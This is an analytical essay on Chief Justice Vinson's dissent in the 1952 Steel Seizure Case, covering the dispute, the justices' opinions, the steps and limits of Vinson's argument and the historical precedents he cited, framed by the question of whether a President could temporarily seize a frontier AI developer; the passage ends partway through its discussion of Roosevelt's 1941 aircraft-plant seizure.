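# Chief Justice Vinson's Youngstown Dissent and the Case for Emergency Seizure of an AI Developer

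## What did Truman do in April 1952, and how did the Supreme Court divide?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the nation's steel mills a few hours before a strike would have shut them. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The decision, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, usually called the Steel Seizure Case, is one of the main American authorities on how far a President may act without Congress. Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued in dissent that a President may take temporary possession of private plants to keep programs enacted by Congress from collapsing, and may hold them until Congress can act.

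A President who wanted temporary control of a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) without a statute that plainly allowed it would need an argument much like Vinson's. Whether it would work depends a good deal on the facts of 1952, because Vinson tied his conclusion closely to them.

### From the contracts to the strike call

After war broke out in Korea in 1950, Congress began a huge rearmament program and worried that the spending would cause inflation. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which gives the President powers over private industry for national defense, let Truman control both wages and prices. He assigned wages to the Wage Stabilization Board and prices to the Office of Price Stabilization. From April 1951, the board could also investigate labor disputes that he referred to it and recommend settlements, but neither side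 had to accept them. So one agency could recommend that the steel companies raise wages while the other refused to let them raise prices, which is roughly what happened.

The steel companies' contracts with the United Steelworkers were due to expire on 31 December 1951. The union asked for higher wages on 1 November and gave notice on 18 December that it would strike when the contracts expired. Federal mediators failed to settle the dispute. On 22 December Truman sent it to the Wage Stabilization Board and asked both sides to keep the mills running in the meantime, and the union put off its strike.

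On 20 March 1952 the Board recommended a general raise averaging 13¼ cents an hour in 1952, another 2½ cents the following January if the union would sign for 18 months, and better terms on matters such as paid holidays and Sunday work. The union accepted. The companies refused unless the government let them raise prices, and Truman (1952) said in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* that they wanted $12 more a ton. He put the cost of the Board's whole package at $4 or $5 a ton, compared with profits of about $19.50 a ton, and said that the law already entitled the companies to a price increase of nearly $3 a ton. Truman gave these figures while making his case against the companies on national radio, but the ABA Journal's *Truman seizes steel mills* gives a similar account of the dispute. It reports that the talks stalled after the price office cut back the industry's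 demands as opportunistic.

On 4 April the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. Bargaining continued until the evening of the 8th and failed. Truman could have let the strike happen or allowed higher steel prices. He could also have used the Taft-Hartley Act, the 1947 labor law that lets the President seek an 80-day court order against a strike that endangers the nation. He told listeners that the union had already voluntarily waited 99 days, and that the steps required before a court order would leave the mills idle for a week or two.

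### What possession meant in practice

Truman signed Executive Order 10340 on 8 April and went on the air at 10:30 that night. The order seized the companies' mills, meaning that the government took possession and control of them without buying them. The companies still owned the mills but no longer had the final say over how to run them. Sawyer signed notices to the companies the same day, 74 according to a Truman Library (1952) photograph caption.

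Little changed on the shop floor. Sawyer called on the president of each company to serve as its operating manager for the United States, subject to his directions. Justice Hugo Black attached the seizure order to his opinion for the Supreme Court. Unless Sawyer decided otherwise, the order kept existing managements in their jobs, collecting and spending money in the companies' own names. It also kept existing contracts in force and let the companies go on paying dividends and interest. No term of the order diverted their profits to the Treasury.

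The companies had most reason to fear Sawyer's power to set "terms and conditions of employment", which he could have used to give the union its raise over their objection and without a price increase to pay for it. The order had no expiry date. Sawyer was to return the mills once he thought possession was no longer necessary for national defense and had reason to believe that production would continue.

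### Congress, Judge Pine and the road to 2 June

The next morning, in a message to Congress, Truman (1952) called government operation of the mills "thoroughly distasteful" and said he wanted it to end quickly. He listed other courses Congress might prefer, such as raising prices, having the workers wait longer without a contract, or even allowing a shutdown. He also said he did not think immediate legislation was essential, and that if Congress did nothing he would keep the mills running and press for a settlement.

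Some senators then proposed amending a spending bill to cut off money for running the mills. In his letter of 21 April to the Senate's presiding officer, Truman (1952) conceded that Congress could "reject the course of action I have followed", but he asked it to specify by law what he should do instead. The government's *Brief for Petitioner* lists more than twenty bills and resolutions that members of Congress introduced between 9 April and 5 May. Congress passed none of them before the Court ruled.

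The companies obeyed Sawyer under protest and went to court, where a judge refused them an emergency order on 9 April. Judge David Pine then took the case and ruled for the companies on 29 April in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). On 30 April he issued a preliminary injunction, which barred Sawyer from keeping the mills while the lawsuit continued. A government lawyer had told Pine that the Constitution limits Congress and the courts but not the President. According to Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress*, the government softened this claim considerably before the Supreme Court, and the claim may well have helped to lose the case.

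The Court of Appeals suspended Pine's injunction the same day, five to four, so the government kept the mills. On 3 May the Supreme Court took the case without waiting for the Court of Appeals to decide it; Justices Felix Frankfurter and Harold Burton objected to the hurry. The Court left Sawyer in possession but barred him from raising wages until it ruled, and settlement talks at the White House, which had been going well, lost momentum. The justices heard argument on 12 and 13 May, voted on the 16th and announced their decision on 2 June, 55 days after Truman signed the order. Truman gave the mills back at once, and the strike he had tried to prevent began.

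### The powers in dispute

Truman's lawyers did not claim that a statute authorized the seizure. Congress had passed two laws under which a President could take private property, but the lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions of either. They described the DPA's procedure as too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. They relied instead on the Constitution, mainly Article II, which sets out the President's powers, and cited its opening grant of "the executive Power" along with two more specific clauses.

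Under the Take Care Clause, the President "shall take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". If Congress votes money for tanks, the President has to see that the army gets them. Nobody disputed that duty in 1952. The disagreement was over whether it also gave the President the power to use means Congress never mentioned, such as taking over a steel mill, when a program would otherwise fail.

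The Commander in Chief power lets the President order a division to hold a hill in Korea. The government argued that it also let him secure the steel for the division's ammunition. Black answered that keeping labor disputes from stopping production is "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. When a state runs a new highway through a farm, for example, the farmer cannot refuse, but the state has to pay. A taking may also be temporary. The government took over a coal mine during the Second World War, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court held that it owed the owner compensation. So the United States could have taken the steel mills if it paid for their use. The justices divided over whether the President could decide to do it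 alone.

Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General, proposed three categories for judging a President's power, based on what Congress has done about the same subject.

The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action. The Selective Service Act of 1948, for example, allowed him to seize a plant if the manufacturer failed to fill an order for weapons. In doing so he would act with both his own authority and all that Congress can delegate, and a challenger would have a very hard time in court.

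Where Congress has been silent, the extent of the president's power is uncertain, and Jackson thought events would usually settle the question before legal theory did. For example, George Washington proclaimed neutrality in 1793, and Congress did not pass a neutrality statute until the following year.

A President's power is weakest when he goes against what Congress wants, whether Congress has said so outright or only implied it. One example is a President who seizes a factory to stop a strike after Congress has voted down a proposal to let him do so. He can win only if the Constitution gives Congress no power over the matter. Justice Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had already provided several ways to deal with such emergencies and Truman had used a different one.

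### Seven opinions

Black's short, categorical opinion for the Court held that Truman had made law by ordering the seizure, and that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress alone, "in both good and bad times". Justice William O. Douglas reached the same result through the Fifth Amendment. He reasoned that a seizure is a taking that the United States must pay for, and that only Congress, which controls the money, can authorize one.

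The other four justices in the majority relied mainly on what Congress had already done. Frankfurter concluded that Congress had deliberately withheld the seizure power in 1947, when it rejected an amendment to the Taft-Hartley bill, and that Presidents had no long, unchallenged practice of seizure that might have supplied it. Jackson placed the seizure in his third category, presidential action incompatible with the will of Congress. Burton found that Congress had prescribed procedures for this type of strike and had kept the choice of seizure for itself. Justice Tom Clark, formerly Truman's Attorney General, believed that a President has extensive powers in a grave emergency but must follow any procedures Congress has laid down for it.

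Vinson, joined in dissent by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, argued that Truman had faithfully executed the defense and price-control laws by saving them from collapse until Congress could act. According to a long-standing report, Vinson had privately assured Truman that a seizure would be lawful. Loyalty to the President explains little about the vote as a whole, since Truman had appointed four of the nine justices and they split two and two.

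Black's opinion formally had a majority because Frankfurter, Douglas, Jackson and Burton joined it. Of the six justices who ruled against Truman, only Clark did not. But the four who joined also wrote separately, which can narrow an opinion a great deal. Frankfurter said the separation of powers was "more complicated and flexible" than Black had made it look. According to Justia, four of the six were moved more by Congress's earlier refusal than by Black's point about lawmaking, and Black's opinion may not lay down a constitutional rule.

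The majority might have split if Congress had never considered plant seizures and had left the President no procedure to follow. Black and Douglas would still have ruled against Truman. Clark's reasoning would have required him to ask how serious the emergency was, and he might well have joined Vinson. Frankfurter expressly declined to say what he would have done, and Burton left open the case of an imminent invasion or attack. Jackson is harder to place. Congress's silence would have moved the case into his uncertain middle category, but he was scathing about emergency powers without a statute, which he thought would have either no beginning or no end.

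Frankfurter left open a second question, whether a President could seize property for a short, explicitly temporary period that would end automatically unless Congress approved. Such a power comes very close to Vinson's theory. In notes of the justices' private conference, reprinted in Annenberg Classroom's *A Decision to Limit Presidential Power*, Douglas rejected any temporary seizure pending action by Congress and added that he would not agree with Frankfurter on the point. Truman's order had no such automatic end, so the six justices in the majority never had to settle the question.

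## What exactly does the dissent argue?

Vinson argued that Truman had a duty to carry out two programs that Congress had enacted, and that on the night of 8 April only a seizure could keep both of them going. Truman could therefore hold the mills until Congress decided what to do. The dissent runs from page 667 to page 710 of volume 343 of the U.S. Reports, the Supreme Court's official series, and about two-fifths of it is a history of what earlier Presidents had done. Vinson spread the argument itself over the other parts and did not number its steps. They come out roughly like this, with page numbers in brackets:

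1. Since the attack on South Korea in June 1950, Congress had ordered and paid for an enormous program of military procurement (668–71).
2. Congress had also enacted price and wage controls, because it feared that rearmament would set off ruinous inflation (671–72).
3. Both programs depended on steel. Procurement needed the mills to keep producing, and price control needed the price of steel to hold steady (672).
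4. Without a seizure, either the strike would stop production and wreck procurement, or the government would have to end the dispute with a large price increase and wreck price control (675–76, 701, 708).
5. The Take Care Clause obliges the President to execute the laws, meaning the whole body of them and not one statute at a time (701–02).
6. When Congress has enacted a goal without saying how to reach it in a crisis, the President may choose a method himself, and no statute forbade this one (684, 702–03).
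7. The United States may take property for public use if it pays, and the Constitution does not reserve that power to Congress (680–81).
8. Seizure was the only method that saved both programs, and Truman used it only to keep things as they were until Congress could act (701, 703, 708).

Vinson concluded that Truman had done his constitutional duty and that the Court should reverse Judge Pine's injunction (710).

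The majority did not deny that Congress had enacted the two programs or that both needed steel. It objected mostly to steps 6 and 7, which concern who may choose the method and who may take the property.

### Two programs that needed steel

The dissent opens with several pages on treaties, alliances and defense budgets. Vinson needed this material to show that Congress had also backed the rearmament, because Truman had sent troops to Korea on his own authority.

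Vinson made this case mainly with spending figures. Congress had appropriated $130 billion for American defense and for military aid to allies since the attack on South Korea in June 1950. Defense Department appropriations had averaged less than $13 billion a year in the three years before the attack. Congress raised them to $48 billion for fiscal year 1951 and $60 billion for 1952, and it was considering a request for another $51 billion. It had also renewed the draft, and the armed forces had grown to more than 3.5 million men. Vinson wrote that most of the extra money was for guns, tanks, ships, planes and ammunition, all of which required steel, as did the new atomic plants and the factories that Congress was encouraging industry to build.

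The other program was price control. When Congress extended the DPA in 1951, a Senate committee warned that the military buying carried "the seed of an economic disaster", using steel as its example. Even before the war, mills running above their theoretical capacity could not meet civilian demand. The military now wanted a large share of that steel, while civilians had more money to spend on what was left.

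### What the officials swore

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952) reprints affidavits that government officials gave in support of the seizure. Vinson relied on them heavily, most of all on the one by Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett. He cited Lovett's statements that 84% of the national output of "certain alloy steel" was going into military items, that 35% of another form of steel was going into ammunition, and that 80% of that ammunition went to Korea.

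The 84% figure, the highest of four Lovett gave, applied to what he called super alloy steel. Military items took 36.6% of alloy steel, 32.4% of stainless steel and 13.5% of carbon steel. Manly Fleischmann, who ran the Defense Production Administration, put military use at a little over 20% of total steel output. Vinson left out the lower numbers. They don't hurt his case much, since Lovett also explained that nobody can build a jet engine without high-alloy steel. But a reader of the dissent alone could easily think the military was taking most of the country's steel.

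The affidavits are less clear about how quickly a strike would have done harm. Henry Fowler, head of the National Production Authority, estimated that it would cut the supply of iron and steel by about 90%. Production of some kinds of ammunition would be hurt at once, because their makers had little of the right steel in stock, and a one-week stoppage could delay engines and turbines by a month. Many other manufacturers could keep going for a while. Fowler thought a strike would paralyze production of nearly all weapons containing steel in about eight weeks.

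Sawyer's own affidavit partly helps the companies. In estimating how a strike of ten to thirty days would affect road building, he assumed that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission would probably still get all the steel they needed that quarter, with other users absorbing the loss. That could not have lasted long. Fowler reported that the industry had shipped about 6.4 million tons in February 1952, of which roughly 936,000 went directly to those two agencies. If shipments fell by 90%, only about 640,000 tons a month would remain, too little for the two agencies even if they got every ton. The affidavits are strong evidence that the country could not withstand a long strike, but weaker evidence that it could not withstand a strike of two or three weeks.

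Vinson answered that nobody could count on a short strike. The two sides had bargained for six months over more than 100 disputed issues, some of them matters of principle, such as whether workers should have to join the union. The companies' lawyers had said the mills would run again "sooner or later". Vinson replied that this would hardly cheer the soldiers waiting for ammunition.

Vinson also stressed that the companies had not contradicted the affidavits. They had asked for an injunction at the start of the lawsuit and argued chiefly that the seizure was illegal whatever the facts. Walter Watson, a vice-president of Youngstown Sheet and Tube, swore that government control would harm his company in ways such as wage increases it could never take back, but he did not discuss whether the army would have enough steel.

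This let Vinson avoid deciding whether courts may review a President's finding that an emergency exists. He assumed that they may (678). Truman's finding would stand even under review, because nothing in the record undermined it. Near the end Vinson wrote that judges must determine independently whether a President was really executing the laws (709), so he was not asking them to defer to the President on the law.

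### Price or shutdown

The argument also depends on the claim that raising steel prices was not an acceptable way to prevent the strike. A large enough increase would have kept the mills open, because the companies would then have been willing to pay the higher wages. Truman told Congress that his stabilization officials believed such an increase would have wrecked their program. Vinson accepted this. "Rather than fail to execute either legislative program," he wrote, "the President acted to execute both."

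The evidence that price concessions would damage price control is thin. Ten officials swore affidavits for the government, and none came from the Office of Price Stabilization. Eight described what a steel shortage would do, and the other two came from the Wage Stabilization Board. On price control, Vinson had Truman's own message to Congress and the Senate committee's general warning from the year before. His wording also grew stronger. On page 701 he wrote that the price concessions would "disrupt" the program, and by page 708 he described Truman as facing its "destruction".

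Vinson did not consider a compromise on price. A figure between the companies' demand and the increase that the law already allowed them might have ended the dispute and weakened price control without destroying it. It is plausible that every other industry would then have threatened a shutdown to get the same treatment, but Vinson did not argue this. Several justices in the majority also thought that Truman should have used procedures that Congress had provided. If any of these options was realistic, Vinson was wrong to call seizure "the only course open to" Truman.

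Vinson added that the cause of the stoppage made no difference, whether the union was fighting the companies over pay or either side was fighting the government over its controls (708). Truman had seized the mills to keep steel coming, and the seizure did so without settling the dispute. On this view, anything that threatened to halt production of a material essential to Congress's programs would raise the same question.

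### From the duty to the seizure

The difficult step in Vinson's argument is inferring a power that no statute mentions from a duty to carry out a program. He took his reasoning from John Marshall, who later became Chief Justice. In 1800, as a member of the House of Representatives, Marshall defended President John Adams for ordering the arrest of Jonathan Robbins under an extradition treaty. No statute specified how the President should carry out the treaty. Marshall said that Congress could prescribe a method, but until then the executive had to perform the treaty "by any means it possesses".

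Vinson applied the same reasoning to steel. Congress had told the President to equip an army but had not said what to do if steel production stopped, so he could choose. Vinson argued that an administrative commission enforces only the statute that created it, while a President has to carry out a "mass of legislation" at once and needs some room to decide how.

But Marshall was talking about means that the executive already had. Adams could issue a warrant and have officers act on it. Truman had no steel mills until he seized them, so Vinson needed a separate argument for the seizure.

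Vinson based the government's power to seize the mills on eminent domain, which the Supreme Court had recognized as a federal power since the 1870s. He said the Constitution did not bar the seizure because the companies were sure to receive just compensation. The companies conceded that the government could take their mills but said that it needed an Act of Congress first. Vinson replied that the Constitution nowhere expressly gives the power of eminent domain to Congress, and that the United States has it by implication because any government must. He saw no reason why such a power should belong to Congress alone, especially when the President might be the only person able to act in time.

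Black, writing for the Supreme Court, answered from the text of the Constitution, which lets Congress make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its own powers and those of every other department and officer of the government. If the government needs some means the Constitution does not mention, this clause suggests that Congress should supply it, even when the President will use it. The biggest weakness in the dissent is probably that Vinson left this clause out when he quoted the main provisions on legislative, executive and judicial power at this stage of his argument, and did not address it elsewhere.

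The promise of compensation does not make the seizure lawful. Vinson wrote that the companies would be paid "if the taking is not otherwise unlawful", so a court must first find the seizure lawful on some other ground. Black noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure.

### The comparison with a judicial stay

Vinson wrote that Truman's seizure of the steel mills "served the same purposes" as a stay (703), a court order that suspends a judgment or holds a situation in place while judges consider a case. If a city wins the right to demolish a house and the owner appeals, for example, a court may halt the demolition because there is little point in hearing the appeal once the house is gone. The Court of Appeals had granted a stay in the steel case when it suspended Judge Pine's order. Vinson argued that without the seizure, the procurement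 or price-control program would have collapsed before Congress could decide what to do, and he wanted Congress to "have something left to act upon" (709).

The comparison to a stay lets Vinson argue that Truman did not have to show that Congress would approve, just as a judge who grants a stay does not have to decide who will finally win. It also limits how long the power lasts. If the President is only holding the mills for Congress, he has no reason to hold them once Congress has decided.

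The comparison with a stay is loose in other respects. A court grants a stay to protect a decision that it or a higher court will make, but Congress did not have to decide anything about the mills, and if it did nothing, Truman kept possession. It is also somewhat unclear what the seizure preserved. Vinson meant the flow of steel, and through it the two programs. For the companies, the status quo was running their own mills, which Truman's order ended. The order also let Sawyer set new terms of employment. The Supreme Court's interim order of 3 May, which also froze wages, looked much more like a real stay.

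### Unlimited power and borrowed power

The government had started with a much bolder claim. In papers filed with Judge Pine on 25 April and reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court record, it argued that the President had "inherent power" to take the mills, meaning power that comes with the office itself, without any grant from Congress. It also argued that the courts had no power to undo a President's action by injunction.

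Vinson defended the seizure without relying on either proposition. He assumed that the courts could restrain Sawyer and that the companies should get their mills back if Truman's order was unconstitutional (677–78). He also complained that much of the argument in the case had been aimed at "straw men". He wrote that nobody was asking the Court to approve unlimited executive power, and that Truman was not acting only on "his own notions of the public welfare" (701). Truman had ruled out any such claim when he told Congress that he would abide by its decision.

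Vinson's argument starts from goals that Congress chose and funded, while the inherent-power theory relies almost entirely on the emergency. Under that theory, the President decides that there is a crisis and acts, with no limit on his purpose or on how long he may continue. A President who thought that the steel companies were too profitable, and who seized the mills to share out the money, could not use Vinson's argument because he could not point to an enacted program. The argument also limits the President's power to what the program needs, and Congress can end his action by passing a law. Vinson quoted an earlier ruling that an emergency does not create power but may provide the occasion for using it (703–04).

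This is a better argument because it puts the President on Congress's side. In Jackson's scheme, a President has the least power when he defies Congress. Vinson was trying to show that Truman had instead saved Congress's own work from collapse.

Black thought this confused what Congress wanted with how the President had decided to get it. He wrote that the order directed that "a presidential policy be executed in a manner prescribed by the President". Congress had voted for weapons and stable prices, but not for putting the Secretary of Commerce in charge of the steel industry. Seizing the mills was a separate policy choice that helped some people and hurt others. Statutes also set limits on how their goals can be pursued. Vinson himself described the right to strike as part of the heart of national labor policy, and a President who puts procurement and price control ahead of that right is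 choosing between Congress's laws as well as executing them.

The authority a president derives from programs Congress has enacted may also be less limited than it seems. Congress funds so many programs that almost any serious disruption will threaten one of them. Vinson suggested one limit when he referred to programs "essential to survival of the Nation" (709), but he did not say who decides which programs qualify.

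### The eight conditions

Vinson tied his conclusion to the facts of April 1952 and never listed the requirements for a lawful seizure. Eight of those facts recur throughout the opinion. He treated some as necessary for a lawful seizure and only found that the others were present.

1. There was an emergency, and the evidence for it stood unrebutted (677–80, 686–87). Vinson clearly thought that an emergency was necessary. He quoted an 1872 ruling that it "must be shown to exist before the taking can be justified", and he declined to say what a President might do on "more tranquil occasions". That nobody had rebutted the evidence was only a fact about this record. He did not say that Truman would have lost if the companies had filed affidavits of their own.

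2. Programs that Congress had enacted would otherwise have failed (670–72, 701, 703). This works as a limit, because the whole argument runs through the duty to execute the laws. Vinson loosened it a little in his historical pages, where he endorsed *In re Neagle*, an 1890 decision that extended the duty beyond the express terms of statutes and treaties.

3. The output of a whole industry was at stake (679). Vinson called this "the central fact of this case" and said that the Court did not have to consider the seizure of a farm, a corner grocery store or even a single industrial plant. He set that question aside without answering it. He could hardly have answered that a single plant was off limits, because he relied on President Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of one aircraft factory as a precedent.

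4. Truman had exhausted the available procedures for settling the dispute (705–08). Vinson presented this as a fact, in reply to the companies' claim that Truman should have gone through the Taft-Hartley Act first. He noted their admission that its emergency procedures were not mandatory. He also spoke only of procedures for settlement, which leaves out statutes that allowed the President to take property.

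5. No statute prohibited the seizure (702–03). It is hard to tell whether Vinson would have insisted on this. He pointed out that in *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915) the Court had approved a President's action that was contrary to an express statute, which suggests that a prohibition might not always be fatal. But he also praised the government's brief in that case and quoted it at length, including a passage that denied any authority to disregard the expressed wishes of Congress. Since he made so much of Truman's willingness to obey Congress, a clear ban on seizure would probably have sunk his argument.

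6. The government took the mills for a public use and owed compensation (680, 702). This is a limit in the full sense, because the Fifth Amendment imposes it. Vinson repeated it when he wrote that the taking of property to carry out legislation was "subject of course" to payment.

7. Possession was temporary and preserved the status quo (701, 703, 708–10). Vinson said that there was "no question" about the first part, so he was reporting a fact. The comparison with a stay makes no sense without it, however, and a President who meant to keep the mills for good could not claim to be holding them for Congress.

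8. Truman reported to Congress at once and promised to obey it (677, 701, 703, 710). Vinson leaned on this repeatedly as proof that Truman was not defying anyone, but he did not make it a requirement. He expressly left open whether a President could choose his own way of carrying out Congress's programs and not tell Congress how he was doing it.

The dissent states only compensation as an outright rule, although its argument also depends on an emergency and an enacted program. A lawyer for a later President could therefore treat most of the list as background. The lawyer could also quote Vinson's view that Presidents should be free to take "at least interim action" to save vital programs (709), since "at least" leaves room for more. Lawyers for the owners could reply that Vinson kept returning to "this record" and "the facts of this case", and did not say how the case should come out if some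 of those facts were missing.

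## Do the historical precedents support it?

In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Vinson argued that precedent supported Truman's order and that its opponents were the ones trying to amend the Constitution. He wrote that presidents had always stepped in to save legislative programs until Congress could act, and that Congress and the courts had consistently approved. He spent eighteen pages on examples, from George Washington to Truman.

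None of Vinson's examples fully matches the steel case, in which a President took over a private business without a statute, away from any battlefield and against the owner's will, to keep things stable until Congress decided. Some involve a President acting until Congress could decide but no private property, while others do involve private property but took place in a war zone or relied on a statute.

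Whether the precedents are enough depends on how much past practice counts. Black gave it almost no weight. Even if earlier Presidents had taken over businesses without authority from Congress, he wrote, Congress had not lost its exclusive power to make the laws. Frankfurter thought practice could help settle what "executive Power" means in Article II, but only if Presidents had followed it systematically and without a break, Congress had long known about it, and nobody had questioned it. Frankfurter's test is more useful here, since no precedent could have helped Truman under Black's.

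### Taft's oil lands

In 1909 President William Howard Taft learned that private parties were acquiring the government's oil lands so quickly that the supply would run out within months. An 1897 act of Congress had expressly allowed citizens to buy these lands. Taft withdrew them from sale anyway, "in aid of proposed legislation", and the Supreme Court upheld him in *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915).

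Taft's withdrawal of public oil lands is the closest support for the idea that a President may preserve something until Congress decides what to do with it. If Taft had waited, Congress could still have passed a law about the lands, but little land would have been left for it to cover. In one respect he was in a weaker position than Truman, because he acted against the words of a statute. Vinson emphasized that no statute prohibited Truman's seizure. He also wrote that the steel shutdown threatened the nation's safety, while the oil was merely important.

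But Taft was dealing with land that the government already owned. People who had hoped to buy it lost their chance, which is a much smaller loss than losing a steel mill. Frankfurter stressed that the government owned the land, although he accepted that the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for public land just as it does for commerce and the armed forces. So *Midwest Oil* helps Vinson show that a President may sometimes act first in an area that belongs to Congress, but not that a President may exercise eminent domain.

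The practice behind Taft's order was also much older and more regular. Presidents had temporarily withdrawn public land 252 times over 80 years, and Congress had let them do it. Clark, like Frankfurter, read the decision as resting on that long acquiescence. The practice also weakens Vinson's point about the 1897 statute, because Presidents were already regularly withdrawing land when Congress passed it. Congress could have expected them to continue whatever the statute said about sales.

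Finally, withdrawing public land leaves it as it was. Congress could have reopened the oil lands at any time, and the oil would still have been in the ground. The steel seizure, by contrast, put the government in charge of private businesses, with power to change their workers' pay.

Vinson also drew on the government's brief for Taft in the case. It was largely the work of John W. Davis, who was then Solicitor General and in 1952 was the steel companies' chief counsel. Davis had argued that in some fields the President may act until Congress takes over. Justia calls the dissent "fortunate" in this, since the brief took precisely the view that Vinson now presented.

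This was embarrassing for Davis, but it proves less than it seems to. A lawyer may argue one side in 1914 and the other in 1952, and two passages in the brief hurt Truman's case. The brief summed up the earlier cases as allowing the President to protect the "agencies, the instrumentalities, or the property of the Government", and the steel mills were none of these. It also said that no one could claim Congress had specifically considered the situation beforehand in any of those cases. By 1952 Congress had debated plant seizures several times.

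### A judge's bodyguard and a railroad strike

Vinson relied on two cases from the 1890s for his broad reading of the Take Care Clause. In *In re Neagle* (1890), the Supreme Court considered whether a federal officer had acted in the line of duty while guarding a Supreme Court justice who was traveling to hear cases. Everyone agreed that no statute specifically authorized the President to assign a guard. The Court held that he did not need such a statute, because his duty to execute the laws extends beyond the express terms of statutes and treaties to obligations that arise from the Constitution itself.

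*Neagle* supports the claim that a President may deal with a danger that Congress has not provided for. It offers little guidance on the means he may use, because the President in that case provided a guard for a federal judge and seized no property. Clark accordingly described the case as one about protecting federal officials from violence.

Marshall's 1800 defense of the arrest of Jonathan Robbins has a similar limit. Justia points out that the extradition treaty took effect as law without a further statute, and considers this enough to distinguish the Robbins case from the steel seizure. Adams was carrying out a specific promise to hand people over, while Truman was inferring the power to seize mills from laws about buying weapons and controlling prices.

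*In re Debs* (1895) is closer to the steel case because it grew out of a labor dispute. During the Pullman railroad strike of 1894, President Grover Cleveland used federal troops in Illinois to keep the mails and interstate commerce moving, although the governor said he did not need them. Cleveland's lawyers also obtained an injunction, which the Supreme Court upheld. According to Vinson, no statute authorized the use of the troops, the Court fully approved of Cleveland's actions, and both houses of Congress passed resolutions commending him.

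In *Debs*, Vinson could point to approval from both Congress and the courts. But Cleveland was clearing away what Clark called "forcible obstruction", and he relied on a judge's injunction rather than taking over the railroads. The steelworkers were planning a lawful strike after their contracts had expired, and they were not blocking anything by force. If Truman had followed Cleveland's example closely, he would have asked a court for an order against the strike.

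### Lincoln's railroads and the army's steamboats

At the start of the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln ordered the seizure of the railroad and telegraph lines leading to Washington, though no statute authorized it. Vinson called this "a most apt precedent", and unlike the oil, bodyguard and Pullman cases, it did involve taking control of private businesses.

In 1862 Congress passed an act on the President's power to seize railroads and telegraphs, which also made it a crime to interfere with the government's operation of them. Frankfurter read the act as ratifying what Lincoln had done, which suggests that Lincoln's actions needed ratifying. Vinson read it as confirming a power Lincoln already had. He cited two supporters of the bill, Senator Wade and Representative Blair, who said this was its only purpose. He also cited four senators who thought the bill unnecessary or feared it might limit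 the President.

Vinson has some good evidence here, since people on both sides of the debate thought Lincoln had not needed permission. The evidence would be better if the debate had been about a strike. As Frankfurter pointed out, Lincoln seized railroads where fighting had already interrupted the movement of troops to the capital. A member of Congress could easily have thought that a commander in chief may take a railroad in those circumstances without thinking he may take a steel mill in Ohio to supply a war in Asia.

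The same problem affects *United States v. Russell* (1872). Army quartermasters had seized three river steamers during the Civil War, citing "imperative military necessity", and the Supreme Court upheld the owner's compensation award. The Court wrote that an officer who takes private property in an extreme emergency is not a trespasser if he can prove the emergency, and that the government must pay in full. The passage covers "impending public danger" as well as war, so Vinson could argue that it applied beyond the battlefield.

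But *Russell* was about payment, so the Court did not have to decide whether an owner could get his property back while the government still wanted it, as the steel companies were asking to do. Clark confined the decision to necessity in an area of combat, and Douglas treated such military seizures as a separate category.

In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852), the Court upheld a judgment against an army officer personally for seizing a wagon train during the Mexican War. It accepted that an emergency could justify such a seizure, but nobody had found that there was one. Congress later paid the judgment for him. Vinson mentioned the case only in a footnote, though it supports him on the general principle. It also shows how strictly courts used to apply that principle, since an officer who misjudged the danger could owe the owner money himself.

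In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Jackson answered arguments from military need by citing the Third Amendment, which says that even in wartime the army may quarter soldiers in a private house only "in a manner to be prescribed by law". If the President needs Congress's permission to house soldiers in a private home, it would be odd if he could take over the steel industry without it. One could reply that the amendment deals with a particular abuse of private homes and that factories are different, but Vinson did not address the argument.

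### Wilson's factories

Vinson described the First World War as another period of presidential initiative. Woodrow Wilson set up a War Labor Board without waiting for Congress to tell him to, seized plants to enforce some of its decisions, and took over the railroads.

Most of these precedents rest on statutes. Vinson's own footnote on the railroads cites a 1916 law that let the President take possession of transportation systems in time of war. Frankfurter counted eleven seizures of industrial facilities by Wilson and concluded that in every one he had acted, or at least claimed to act, under authority from Congress. If that is right, these seizures don't show what Wilson thought he could do without Congress.

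Lawyers have disagreed about the legal basis for one of them, the seizure of the gunmaker Smith & Wesson in September 1918. In 1944 Attorney General Francis Biddle told a House committee that no statute of the time could have supported it, so it must have rested on the President's own power. Frankfurter replied that Biddle had been trying to justify a later seizure of his own, and cited a 1919 letter as evidence that the officers who took the plant believed they were acting under a statute.

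In Clark's account of the same seizures, the army took Smith & Wesson after the company failed to deliver on a compulsory order issued the week before. On the same day, it served a compulsory order on an enameling company in Pennsylvania and seized its plant. Wilson's officials completed the statutory steps there within hours, which makes it harder to argue in Truman's defense that Presidents in a hurry have to act without a statute.

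Vinson's best evidence from the period is probably a remark by Senator Warren Harding. In 1918 Harding opposed a bill to let Wilson take over communications lines, because he thought a President who needed them "ought to" seize them anyway. Presidential seizure power therefore had at least one prominent supporter in Congress, although Congress passed the statute that Harding thought unnecessary.

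### The aircraft plant at Inglewood

Vinson's strongest example of a plant seizure is from 1941. On 9 June, six months before Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt seized the North American Aviation plant at Inglewood, California, where a strike had interrupted military aircraft production. His order cited his powers under "the Constitution and laws" and as Commander in Chief, in much the same words that Truman used in 1952.

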